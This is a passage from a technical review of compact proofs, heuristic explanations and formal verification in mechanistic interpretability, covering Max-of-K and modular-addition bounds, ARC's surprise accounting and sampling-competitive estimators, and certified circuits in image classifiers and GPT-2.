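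| Alteration | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues considered the last alteration especially informative because it also reduced the loss, which the representation account doesn't predict. It reduced the loss for addition modulo 53 too. Wu and colleagues explain this by again splitting ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 parts sum to zero across the neurons, so switching to absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal.

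The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. A tight bound, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation, because the proof has to show that the real network stays close to the idealized one. But a bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may be at fault. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset proof may have made stronger worst-case assumptions than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a program is itself an informal step.

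That step matters here because the same people wrote the coset proof and the rival explanation. They did make some allowance for the coset account, which doesn't mention the bias added to the logits. That bias would have loosened the bound, so they trained separate networks without one, but the bounds were still 0%. They also point to specific gaps in the account. For instance, it requires a neuron's two contributions to cancel for the right set of shuffles, but doesn't say how far from zero the sum must be for the others, so the proof has to assume the worst case. The representation account leaves even more unspecified, since it treats the ReLU calculation as a black box.

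A tight bound also doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes pizza networks, which Yip and colleagues studied, in terms of approximate cosets. In one such network, for addition modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, because 59/15 is about 3.93. These evenly spaced numbers form only an approximate coset, because 59 is prime and the group has no nontrivial proper subgroups. The paper argues that pizza networks and the "clock" networks that Nanda and colleagues described both combine such sets in an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The same neurons can fit this higher-level description and also act as boxes under a curve, and the bound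 on the integration error would be the same under either description.

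## Why small errors add up in short proofs, and what could replace worst-case bounds

The short proofs about Max-of-K and modular addition lose most of their tightness in the step that compares an idealized network with the real one. Much of the difference between the two is made up of small leftover terms with no known pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. In the real networks, these errors mostly cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to bound them as if they combined in the worst possible way.

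### The leftovers of the QK circuit

The clearest example is the QK circuit in the Max-of-K network. Its table of attention scores is the product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, Q, K, and the embedding of the number the head might attend to. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into its strongest components and a leftover, taking two components out of each embedding and one each out of Q and K. Multiplying everything out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. A program can calculate 35 of them exactly with little computation, because each contains at least one simple component. The remaining term is the product of the four leftovers, whose entries look like random draws from a normal distribution.

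This term has almost no effect. Only the differences between entries in the same row affect attention, and in the closely studied network the largest such difference is 1.85. On the same scale (before the network divides all scores by √32), increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. So the term never shifts the balance between two numbers by more than increasing one of them by about a quarter would. Gross told Filan he thinks the network performs better with only the first component of the circuit.

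But a prover has to multiply the four matrices together to establish 1.85. This takes about 262,000 multiplications, which is the work that a shorter proof should avoid. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues compare four ways to bound the difference. The last column divides each bound by 7 to convert it into steps of size.

| Method | What it skips | Bound | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|
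| Largest difference within a row | Nothing | 1.85 | 0.26 |
| Twice the largest entry | Comparing the entries in each row | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Max row-diff trick, used once | The last of the three multiplications | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Max row-diff trick, used recursively | All three multiplications | 97 | 14 |

Doubling the largest entry saves almost no computation, since the prover still has to compute the whole product. The max row-diff trick, which bounds a product by ignoring any cancellation within it, can replace the last of the three multiplications. That multiplication takes the most computation because it produces the full 64 × 64 table. Used only there, the trick gives a bound of 7.9, or 5.7 if the prover first removes two components from all four matrices. The recursive version applies the trick at all three multiplications, so it only has to go through the roughly 6,000 entries of the four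 matrices, but it ignores cancellation each time.

More familiar inequalities do no better. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four leftovers gives a bound of 43, but finding those values takes more computation than the recursive trick. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes about as little computation as the recursive trick but gives a bound of 2,732, or about 390 steps, when the numbers only go up to 63.

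With a bound of 14 steps, the proof cannot rule out that the head attends to 30 as much as to 44. Only about 40% of sequences have every smaller number at least 14 below the maximum, so the proof cannot certify most of the rest. For the closely studied network, with a low-rank treatment of the direct path, switching from the single to the recursive trick lowers the proven accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

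### Why the gap compounds

Suppose we add n terms, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we square the sum, each term multiplied by itself gives 1, and the products of different terms average to zero. The square is therefore n on average, so the sum is typically about √n in size. In the worst case, all the signs agree and its size is n. With 100 terms, the typical size is 10 and the worst case is 100.

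Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum like this. With 32 terms, the worst case is √32, or about 5.7, times the typical size. Multiplying by another matrix makes every entry a sum of such sums, so the ratio grows by another factor of 5.7. For four matrices, which take three multiplications, it is about 181. The ratio for the leftovers is close to this. According to Gross and colleagues, the Frobenius norm of their product is about 12, while the product of their separate norms is 1,932, or 161 times as large. The recursive bound of 97 is only about 52 times the exact value of 1.85, partly because 1.85 is the largest of many thousands of differences, not a typical one.

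In a large network, the ratio grows much faster. With a width of 4,096, each multiplication increases it by a factor of 64, so after ten multiplications the worst case would be about 10¹⁸ times the typical size. This is only a rough guide, because real weights are not independent coin flips, but it shows why better inequalities alone are unlikely to be enough. An inequality that improves the bound by a factor of ten would offset only about half of one multiplication on a logarithmic scale.

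Filan asked what is so bad about just multiplying the matrices. Gross conceded that it isn't that bad, even in a large network, but a prover can't do this when there are nonlinearities such as ReLU between them.

### Changing the network

One remedy is to fine-tune the network (train it a little more) so that the leftovers shrink, though they don't have to disappear. The recursive bound is proportional to the product of all four leftovers' sizes, so reducing each to 37% of its size would lower the bound from 97 to about 1.85. Gross was advising projects on this when he spoke to Filan in early 2025. In his earlier seminar slides, he suggests doing this with Lagrange multipliers on parts of the proof, which amounts to penalizing the network in training for whatever loosens the bound.

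The result would still be a full proof, but about the fine-tuned network rather than the original. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the fine-tuned version and check that it performs as well as the original. Fine-tuning is less drastic than training a network from the start to be easier to interpret, but it still leaves the original network unexplained.

It also works only for leftovers that no task uses. In a network that does many things at once, an activation that is noise for one task may be essential for another. For this case, Gross suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal, meaning their dot products are close to zero, so a network can store many features in the same space with little interference. But to verify this for a million random vectors, a prover must calculate about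 500 billion dot products, and according to Gross, doing much better would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

Vectors that follow a rule are much easier to verify. For example, there are 101³, or about a million, polynomials of degree at most two in arithmetic modulo 101. We can represent each by a vector with 101² = 10,201 entries, one for each pair (x, y), with a 1 where the polynomial's value at x is y and a 0 everywhere else. Each vector then has 101 ones. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two values of x, so their vectors share at most two ones, and the cosine of the angle between them is at most 2/101, or about 0.02. This bound holds for every pair, so we don't need to check all 500 billion pairs individually.

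A proof about such a network would be just as certain. But it would be difficult to get a network to use the arrangement, because training determines where features go, and the resulting placement may be useful, for example by keeping related features close together. Gross proposed the idea but did not report trying it.

### Checking a random sample

Filan suggested leaving the network unchanged and calculating only a random sample of the entries in the product of the leftover matrices. If the sampled entries are all small, the rest probably are too. Gross called this "a great approach" and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him.

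If 50 randomly chosen entries are all small, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the table's entries are large. Computing one entry takes about 2,000 multiplications, so 50 entries take about 100,000, compared with 262,000 for the whole table. The reduction in computation would be much greater for a larger vocabulary, because the number of entries needed for a given level of confidence doesn't depend on the size of the table.

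A prover can't turn a claim about most of the entries into a claim about accuracy without knowing how the network uses them. The table has 4,096 entries, and 6% of them is about 240. Those could include all 64 diagonal entries, which give the score with which the last number attends to itself. Every sequence uses one of these, so every sequence could be affected. The prover could avoid this by calculating the diagonal exactly and sampling the rest.

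The method gives up certainty in a controlled way. The probability comes from the prover's random choice of entries, so it holds even if someone chose the weights to mislead, as long as they did so before the draw. The guarantee is lost if the prover can repeat the draw until she likes the result. Combining several such bounds is an open problem. Different paths through a network share some matrices, so errors in their bounds may not be independent, and Gross told Filan that he hadn't worked out the details. He started with proofs partly because the rules for combining them are much clearer.

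### The case against strict proofs

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) welcomes the evidence from the Max-of-K results that shorter proofs go with better explanations, but calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound.

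ARC sees this as an instance of a general problem, the difficulty of proving a lack of structure. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has found a reason to doubt it. Similarly, the outputs of good cryptographic hash functions look random, but nobody can prove that they are. If a network works partly because its leftovers have no pattern, proving that it works may be infeasible for the same reason.

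ARC's alternative, set out in a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, is to presume independence. We treat two quantities as unrelated unless someone points out a reason they should be related, and make our best guess on that basis. For π, the best guess is that a tenth of the digits are zeros. ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation or heuristic argument. It is defeasible, meaning new information can overturn it.

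Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. ARC gives the example of two connected neurons in an image network that both detect curves, one in a later layer than the other. A researcher who looks at the weights between them will conclude that the earlier neuron helps to activate the later one. She could be wrong, because a third neuron might detect the same curves and cancel the effect. She would have to examine the whole network to rule this out, but most people would accept her conclusion until someone finds such a neuron.

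The leftovers of the QK circuit provide a small test of the presumption of independence. Gross and colleagues filled the four matrices with random entries 100 times and measured the largest difference within a row of the product. It averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so presuming independence gives an estimate of about 1.3. This is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the proven bound of 97 is, but it is about four standard deviations too low. The real leftovers have a little structure, with larger errors for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect this is because the gap between the maximum and the next number is usually wider when the maximum is large, so the network can tolerate more noise there. An estimate that took this structure into account would presumably be higher.

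ARC's draft explanation of the whole Max-of-K network, by Gabriel Wu, roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs' bounds. We should not make too much of this comparison, because a lower bound has to stay below the true accuracy and an estimate does not. Guessing 99% for every network would also have come close.

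### Surprise accounting

Since closeness to the truth is not enough, ARC needs another way to grade heuristic explanations. It proposes surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a phenomenon still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

The first part counts how many things in the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon would be if everything else were left to chance. ARC compares the two parts to a proof's length and tightness, with the advantage that both are in bits and can be added. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

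ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs and feed into one last gate. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. We might then notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so each output now has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits.

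Next, we might compare the NOT gates in the two halves, which have 15 pairs of corresponding positions. In the first layer, exactly one position of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers, either both have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance that the last gate outputs TRUE from 75% to about 78%. Finally, we might notice that each of the seven AND or OR gates in the top half has the opposite type of gate in the bottom half. The bottom half therefore always outputs the negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

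| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation happens to be a proof, but it didn't have to be. If the circuit had computed a hash function, the best explanation might have been that its outputs are effectively random. If a network has memorized unrelated facts, ARC would accept a lookup table as its explanation, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

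The count is slightly less objective than a FLOP count, because someone has to decide what the alternatives were each time something "worked out". A different list of possible gates would give a different number of bits. ARC hopes to avoid case-by-case judgments by starting from a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and using gradient descent to minimize the total surprise while the network trains.

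### Competing with sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more concrete target. It starts from a plan to train a model against a "catastrophe detector", a program that labels each output as catastrophic or not. The developer wants to know the probability of a catastrophe, but if that probability is far below one in a million, a million random inputs will probably not produce one.

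Knowing how the system works can help here. Suppose the detector goes off only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. This reduction depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If the same rare inputs tended to trigger all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹².

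ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than its list of weights (up to a constant factor), from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. With 1/ε² samples, the expected squared error of sampling is ε² times the variance of the output, so the algorithm's error must be no larger than that. ARC requires the algorithm to answer a family of randomly chosen questions about the network so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

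The algorithm must also be mechanistic, which ARC doesn't define formally. Roughly, it should deduce the answer from the network's structure rather than generalize from examples. Suppose an uninformative explanation suggests that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and the algorithm runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to think the other inputs resemble these. Compact proofs are under much the same restriction, since they can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

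ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as large and opaque as the network. This differs greatly from most interpretability research, and from Gross's hope that short proofs would also teach us something.

By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random inputs, such as estimating how much of a space satisfies a set of random linear constraints. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) followed with a result for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The task is to estimate a given network's average output from its weights. The networks have only MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

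The basic idea is easiest to see with a single neuron. If the input z to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A sample of 10,000 inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues use a method called cumulant propagation:

1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.
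2. At each weight matrix, calculate how the matrix changes the cumulants.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the new cumulants with the first terms of a series.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. The covariance between two different neurons gets smaller in wider networks, but the variance of a single neuron does not, so an approximation that works for covariances fails for variances. When Wu and colleagues removed the steps that correct for this, the error stopped shrinking with width.

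They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU, but they also tested ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10–100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These factors refer to FLOPs, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

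The results for rare events are more relevant to the catastrophe detector. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of a four-layer network so that each output measured whether a value exceeded 3, and gave their method about as many FLOPs as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

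All of this applies to untrained networks. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction; the inductive step, extending it to trained networks, has not been done and is likely to be much harder. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can matter a lot, so the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track, and that advice would have to be updated after every training step. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which exists for random numbers but not for a language model's input text. ARC has since started a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

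### Whether a revisable estimate is enough

ARC accepts that an estimate is not a guarantee if new information can overturn it. But it argues that a conclusion can still be robust if we have searched thoroughly enough for structure that would change it. A proof about a large network would give certainty, but it may only establish a bound of 0%, which is useless.

The reply depends on knowing when a search has been thorough enough. Surprise accounting provides a partial test, which is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. They match in the Boolean circuit, but the person who judged this had also built the circuit. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by only 0.08 bits, so someone without that knowledge who was looking for clear improvements might have stopped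 at 107 bits, one step before an explanation with 23. ARC's plan to build the explanation during training is partly meant to address this problem, since an algorithm that tracks structure as it forms should have less to search for afterwards.

A more serious loss is that a heuristic estimate can be too favorable because it leaves out a harmful mechanism, as in the example of the three conditions that turn out to be related, whereas such an omission can never improve a proven bound. This matters most if someone trains a model until its estimated risk is low, because training might then favor whatever the estimate misses. ARC therefore aims for an estimator that is robust to such training. The theorem about random networks doesn't provide this, since it bounds only the average error over random weights and allows large errors for selected weights.

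Gross has suggested a compromise, which he stresses is his own reading of heuristic arguments and not ARC's. It would use strict proofs for the parts of the network with known structure, and heuristic or sampling-based estimates only for the parts that seem to have none. In Max-of-K, this would mean calculating the 35 structured terms of the QK circuit exactly and assuming that the product of the leftovers is about as large as it would be by chance. The accuracy bound would then depend on one explicit assumption about one small term. Others could test that assumption, much as Gross and colleagues did when they compared the leftovers with random matrices and found them somewhat larger than expected.

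## What a machine checks, and what is taken on trust

The strict bounds for Max-of-K contain no explicit assumption about unexplained terms, but they still rely on things that no computer has checked. Gross and colleagues accurately call their proof strategies "computer-assisted", because a computer runs the certificate computation, C, as a program in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. People wrote the soundness argument, Q, as theorems and proofs on paper, which readers have to check themselves. All the proofs printed in the paper belong to Q. The paper includes no traces of C, but the code and a store of generated data are public, so readers can rerun it.

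The later proofs about modular addition and group multiplication divide the work in the same way, with the machine doing the arithmetic and people vouching for what it means. These teams could put Q into a proof assistant, but they have not, so their results are not machine-checked in the sense that a Lean proof is.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the result to mean what it says. For a compact proof, it has five main parts:

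| Part | Example of a failure | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness argument (Q) | An inequality fails for some unusual weights | A formal proof of Q in Lean or Coq |
| Code for C | The program tries one order of the tokens where Q requires two | Writing C inside the proof assistant, or proving that the code matches Q |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Rounding turns a narrow loss into a win | Exact fractions, or proven limits on the rounding error |
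| Hardware | A memory fault changes a digit | Repeating the run on different machines |
| Theorem statement | The distribution D leaves out inputs that matter | Careful reading by people |

Max-of-4 provides a partial test of Q and the code, because brute force gives each network's exact accuracy. Any bound above that accuracy must come from an error. But this test would miss many errors in the looser proofs. If a mistake raised a sub-cubic bound from 0.60 to 0.70, the bound would still be far below the exact accuracy of 0.999 and would pass the test. For sequences of 20 numbers, there is no exact accuracy to compare with.

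The theorem statement stays in the trusted base no matter how much of the rest we formalize. Someone has to read it and also check that its weights match those of the network in use.

### Rounding errors

Q is about real numbers, but C uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the total unchanged. Max-of-4 happens to have exactly 16,777,216 sequences, so a program that counted correct sequences one by one in this format could count them all. For sequences of five numbers, the count could not go past 16,777,216, though there are about 1.07 billion sequences.

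That error would make the bound too low, which is safe. Rounding in a comparison can make it too low or too high. If a wrong answer's logit exceeds the right answer's by a millionth, rounding might reverse their order, and C would count a failure as a success.

Gross and colleagues treat the difference between floating-point and real numbers as a separate component of the proof, which they describe in an appendix. C could simply count a case as correct only if the right answer leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. This would probably lower the Max-of-K bounds only slightly, since the sums are short and most leads are much larger than a millionth.

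The harder part is proving how large the rounding error can be. Gross and colleagues cite several tools that could help. Flocq is a Coq library for proving floating-point algorithms correct, VCFloat2 analyzes rounding errors in Coq, and LAProof is a library of formal proofs about linear algebra programs. The softmax also needs exponentials, and Akbarpour et al. verified an implementation of the floating-point exponential in 2010. Someone would still have to connect these results to the code that runs.

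Rounding also affects what the theorem is about, because the network itself runs in floating point. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if we work from left to right and 1 if we subtract first. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different logits on hardware that adds in a different order. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) ran into this problem when comparing two algebraically equivalent versions of a network, whose outputs seemed to differ considerably in a 16-bit format. When Somani did the conversion in 64-bit arithmetic and the comparison in 32-bit, the largest difference in any logit was about 0.00007.

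### What a proof assistant would take

We could remove most of these gaps by doing everything inside a proof assistant, but proof assistants are slow. Gross and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing such a simple task. They note that formal reasoning takes a lot of computation and that any verification project has a large fixed overhead, however efficient the verification is. Very few large software projects have been verified. They cite two, a compiler and the core of an operating system, and consider neither comparable to a large transformer. Gross wrote his 2021 doctoral thesis on the performance of proof-based software at scale.

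If a proof assistant took a millisecond to check each arithmetic operation, then based on the reported FLOP counts, a typical sub-cubic proof would take about 35 minutes, the cubic proof about nine hours, and brute force about 4,500 years. Brute force takes only a minute and a half in PyTorch, but in a proof assistant, proof length could determine whether full formal checking is feasible.

Formalizing only Q would take less work, and a team would only have to do it once, because Q holds for any weights. C could still run as ordinary fast code, though that code would stay in the trusted base. Coq can also generate a runnable program from a definition that people have proved theorems about, which would reduce the risk that the code computes something other than what the proof describes.

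In three projects from 2026, researchers translate claims about a network's mechanism into a form that more general software can check, instead of writing a soundness argument for each task.

### Circuits that a network verifier accepts

A circuit that passes an ablation test on sampled inputs may fail on inputs very close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in image classifiers and developed a search for circuits that provably don't fail in this way. They require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output on every input in a continuous region around some chosen images:

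‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region.

Here, running the circuit means running the network with everything outside the circuit set to zero. A verifier normally takes one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. They then use α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and try removing one part at a time, leaving it out only if the verifier can prove that the rest still satisfies the condition.

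They compared this with the same search using samples instead of proofs. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits for each dataset. A part is a neuron for MNIST and a convolutional filter for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole region | Parts, sampled | Parts, proven | Time, sampled | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
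| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proven circuits all hold on the whole region by construction. They have on average only one to three more parts than the sampled circuits, but take thousands of times longer to find.

Hadad and colleagues also replace zero ablation with a worst-case test. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's output for every set of values that the parts outside the circuit jointly produce on some input in a region. This is pessimal ablation, limited to values that can occur together. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation pass this test, depending on the dataset and method.

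Hadad and colleagues also study what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose three parts output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one part changes the output for some input, but removing both copies of x₁ does not, so a search that removes parts one at a time would stop too early. They prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary ablation tests don't guarantee this property, but the paper's two robustness conditions together do, provided that the ablation region includes the input region and any mixture of activations from the ablation region can also occur there.

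These proofs show that a circuit imitates the network near certain images, not that the network classifies those images correctly. They are also possible only for networks that verifiers can handle. Hadad and colleagues used standard benchmark networks and acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

### Checking the verifier

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network and the circuit on that input and seeing whether they differ. But if the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, there is no input to test, and the user has to trust the verifier's code and arithmetic. The solution is for the verifier to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

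For instance, suppose a counterexample would have to satisfy x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two conditions gives x + y ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the first. The certificate lists the conditions to add and the multiplier for each. Every finite system of linear inequalities without a solution has such a certificate. Checking it takes a few additions and multiplications, so a proof assistant could do it with exact fractions, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

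With ReLUs, the conditions are linear only once we fix which neurons are on, so the certificate needs a separate entry for each combination of on and off neurons the verifier had to check. The certificate means we don't have to trust the verifier, but it may be long.

### Solver-checked circuits in a modified GPT-2

Somani uses exact arithmetic and an SMT solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe a circuit together with the opposite of the claim about it. If no values satisfy them all, the claim is true, and otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. Somani checks four properties:

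- The circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of the prompt do not affect the answer.
- Each connection in the circuit matters, meaning that removing it changes the answer on at least one input.
- Small changes to the final vector do not affect the answer.

The answer here is a choice between two tokens, such as a single or double closing quotation mark, rather than among the whole vocabulary.

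Somani first proved all four for circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, on two tasks with 128 possible inputs each. The method didn't work directly for a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which makes the solver's conditions nonlinear. It was also hard to find small circuits that were exactly right. In the last round of the search, the best circuit for closing quotation marks got 511 of 512 new prompts right. A circuit for closing brackets got all 512, but only by keeping all 144 of the network's attention heads.

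Somani therefore changed the network until it contained a circuit that could be verified:

1. Train a GPT-2-size model with piecewise-linear substitutes for the softmax and the MLP's activation function.
2. Remove the rescaling steps by further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087.
3. Replace the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that choose positions from the tokens and their order.
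4. Retrain only the value and output matrices of those heads, with all other weights frozen.
5. Extract a circuit again, which now consists of the embedding, the first MLP and one of the two program heads, joined by three connections.

This circuit has all four properties on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the check took 67 seconds. The proof that small changes to the final vector don't change the answer needs only one inequality. Suppose the right token leads a rival by m, and their columns in the unembedding are u and u′. If every entry of the final vector changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε‖u − u′‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The right token therefore stays ahead of that rival as long as ε < m/‖u − u′‖₁. The smallest such limit over the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015.

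The calculation uses exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors. But the theorem is about the exact-fraction version of the circuit, whose logits differ from PyTorch's by up to about 10⁻⁸. Somani also publishes hashes of the prompts and the frozen weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does, so others can confirm that they have the same prompts and weights.

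By the standards of compact proofs, this is close to brute force, because the program works through the circuit separately for each prompt. Somani acknowledges that running all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare the answers. The proof adds exact arithmetic and a claim about small changes that covers infinitely many vectors. It does not cover other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample among them.

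The proof also gives little information about how the full network does the task. The circuit can do the task alone, but the full network rarely needs the circuit's attention head. When Somani disabled both program heads, the network still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The original network, without the programs, had nearly the same backup route.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing an explanation. Somani took a quotation-mark circuit derived from Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, fitted a small ReLU network to its behavior, and wrote a program that agreed with it on every example in a dataset. The solver then found a short input on which the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one. The guarantee failed, but the counterexample ruled out an explanation that had fit all the data.

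### Attention near a given input

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with unmodified GPT-2 models but make narrower claims. They start from one input and consider every set of embedding vectors that differs from the input's own embeddings by at most ε in each entry. They ask, for example, whether an attention head still attends most to the same token throughout this region.

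Interval propagation gives loose bounds because it treats related quantities as independent. If x lies between −1 and 1, intervals allow x − x to be anything from −2 to 2. Zhang and colleagues instead write each quantity as a polynomial in a shared set of unknowns, so x − x is exactly zero. They also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

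Zhang and colleagues applied the method to two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as attending to repeated names. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, one head attended most to the expected token every time. With ε = 0.0005, they could certify this for all 60 prompts, but for the other head they could certify it for only one. They describe the difference as invisible when looking at single inputs. That is a little strong, because the second head attended to the expected token on only 36 of the 60 original prompts.

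The regions are also very small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001–0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token substitution, so the certified region contains no text other than the original. They also tried a much larger region containing five paraphrases of a sentence, using BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters. The share of attention patterns they could certify ranged from 0% to 57%.

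For the first layer, the bounds on which token gets the most attention come entirely from formulas. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate all the preceding layers by a linear function and need a limit on the error. They estimate this limit from 30 sampled points near the input and add a safety margin. Their checks of GPT-2's next-token predictions similarly multiply a sampled estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, they certified two predictions that an attack then changed. When they raised the factor to 2, the attack found no more false certificates, but the share of predictions they could certify at ε = 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%.

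Zhang and colleagues say that all their certified results are sound, partly because they can fall back on a proven limit on the approximation error. On a small test network, the sampled limit was at most 1.33% of the proven one, which they take as evidence that sampling is safe. But a sampled limit can be below the proven one and still be smaller than the true error. The comparison mainly shows that the proven limit is at least 75 times larger, so many certificates might fail if they used it. The results beyond the first layer are better described as well-tested estimates. They are also weaker than what Filan's suggestion of sampling matrix entries would give, because a safety factor has no stated probability of error.

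### Comparing the guarantees

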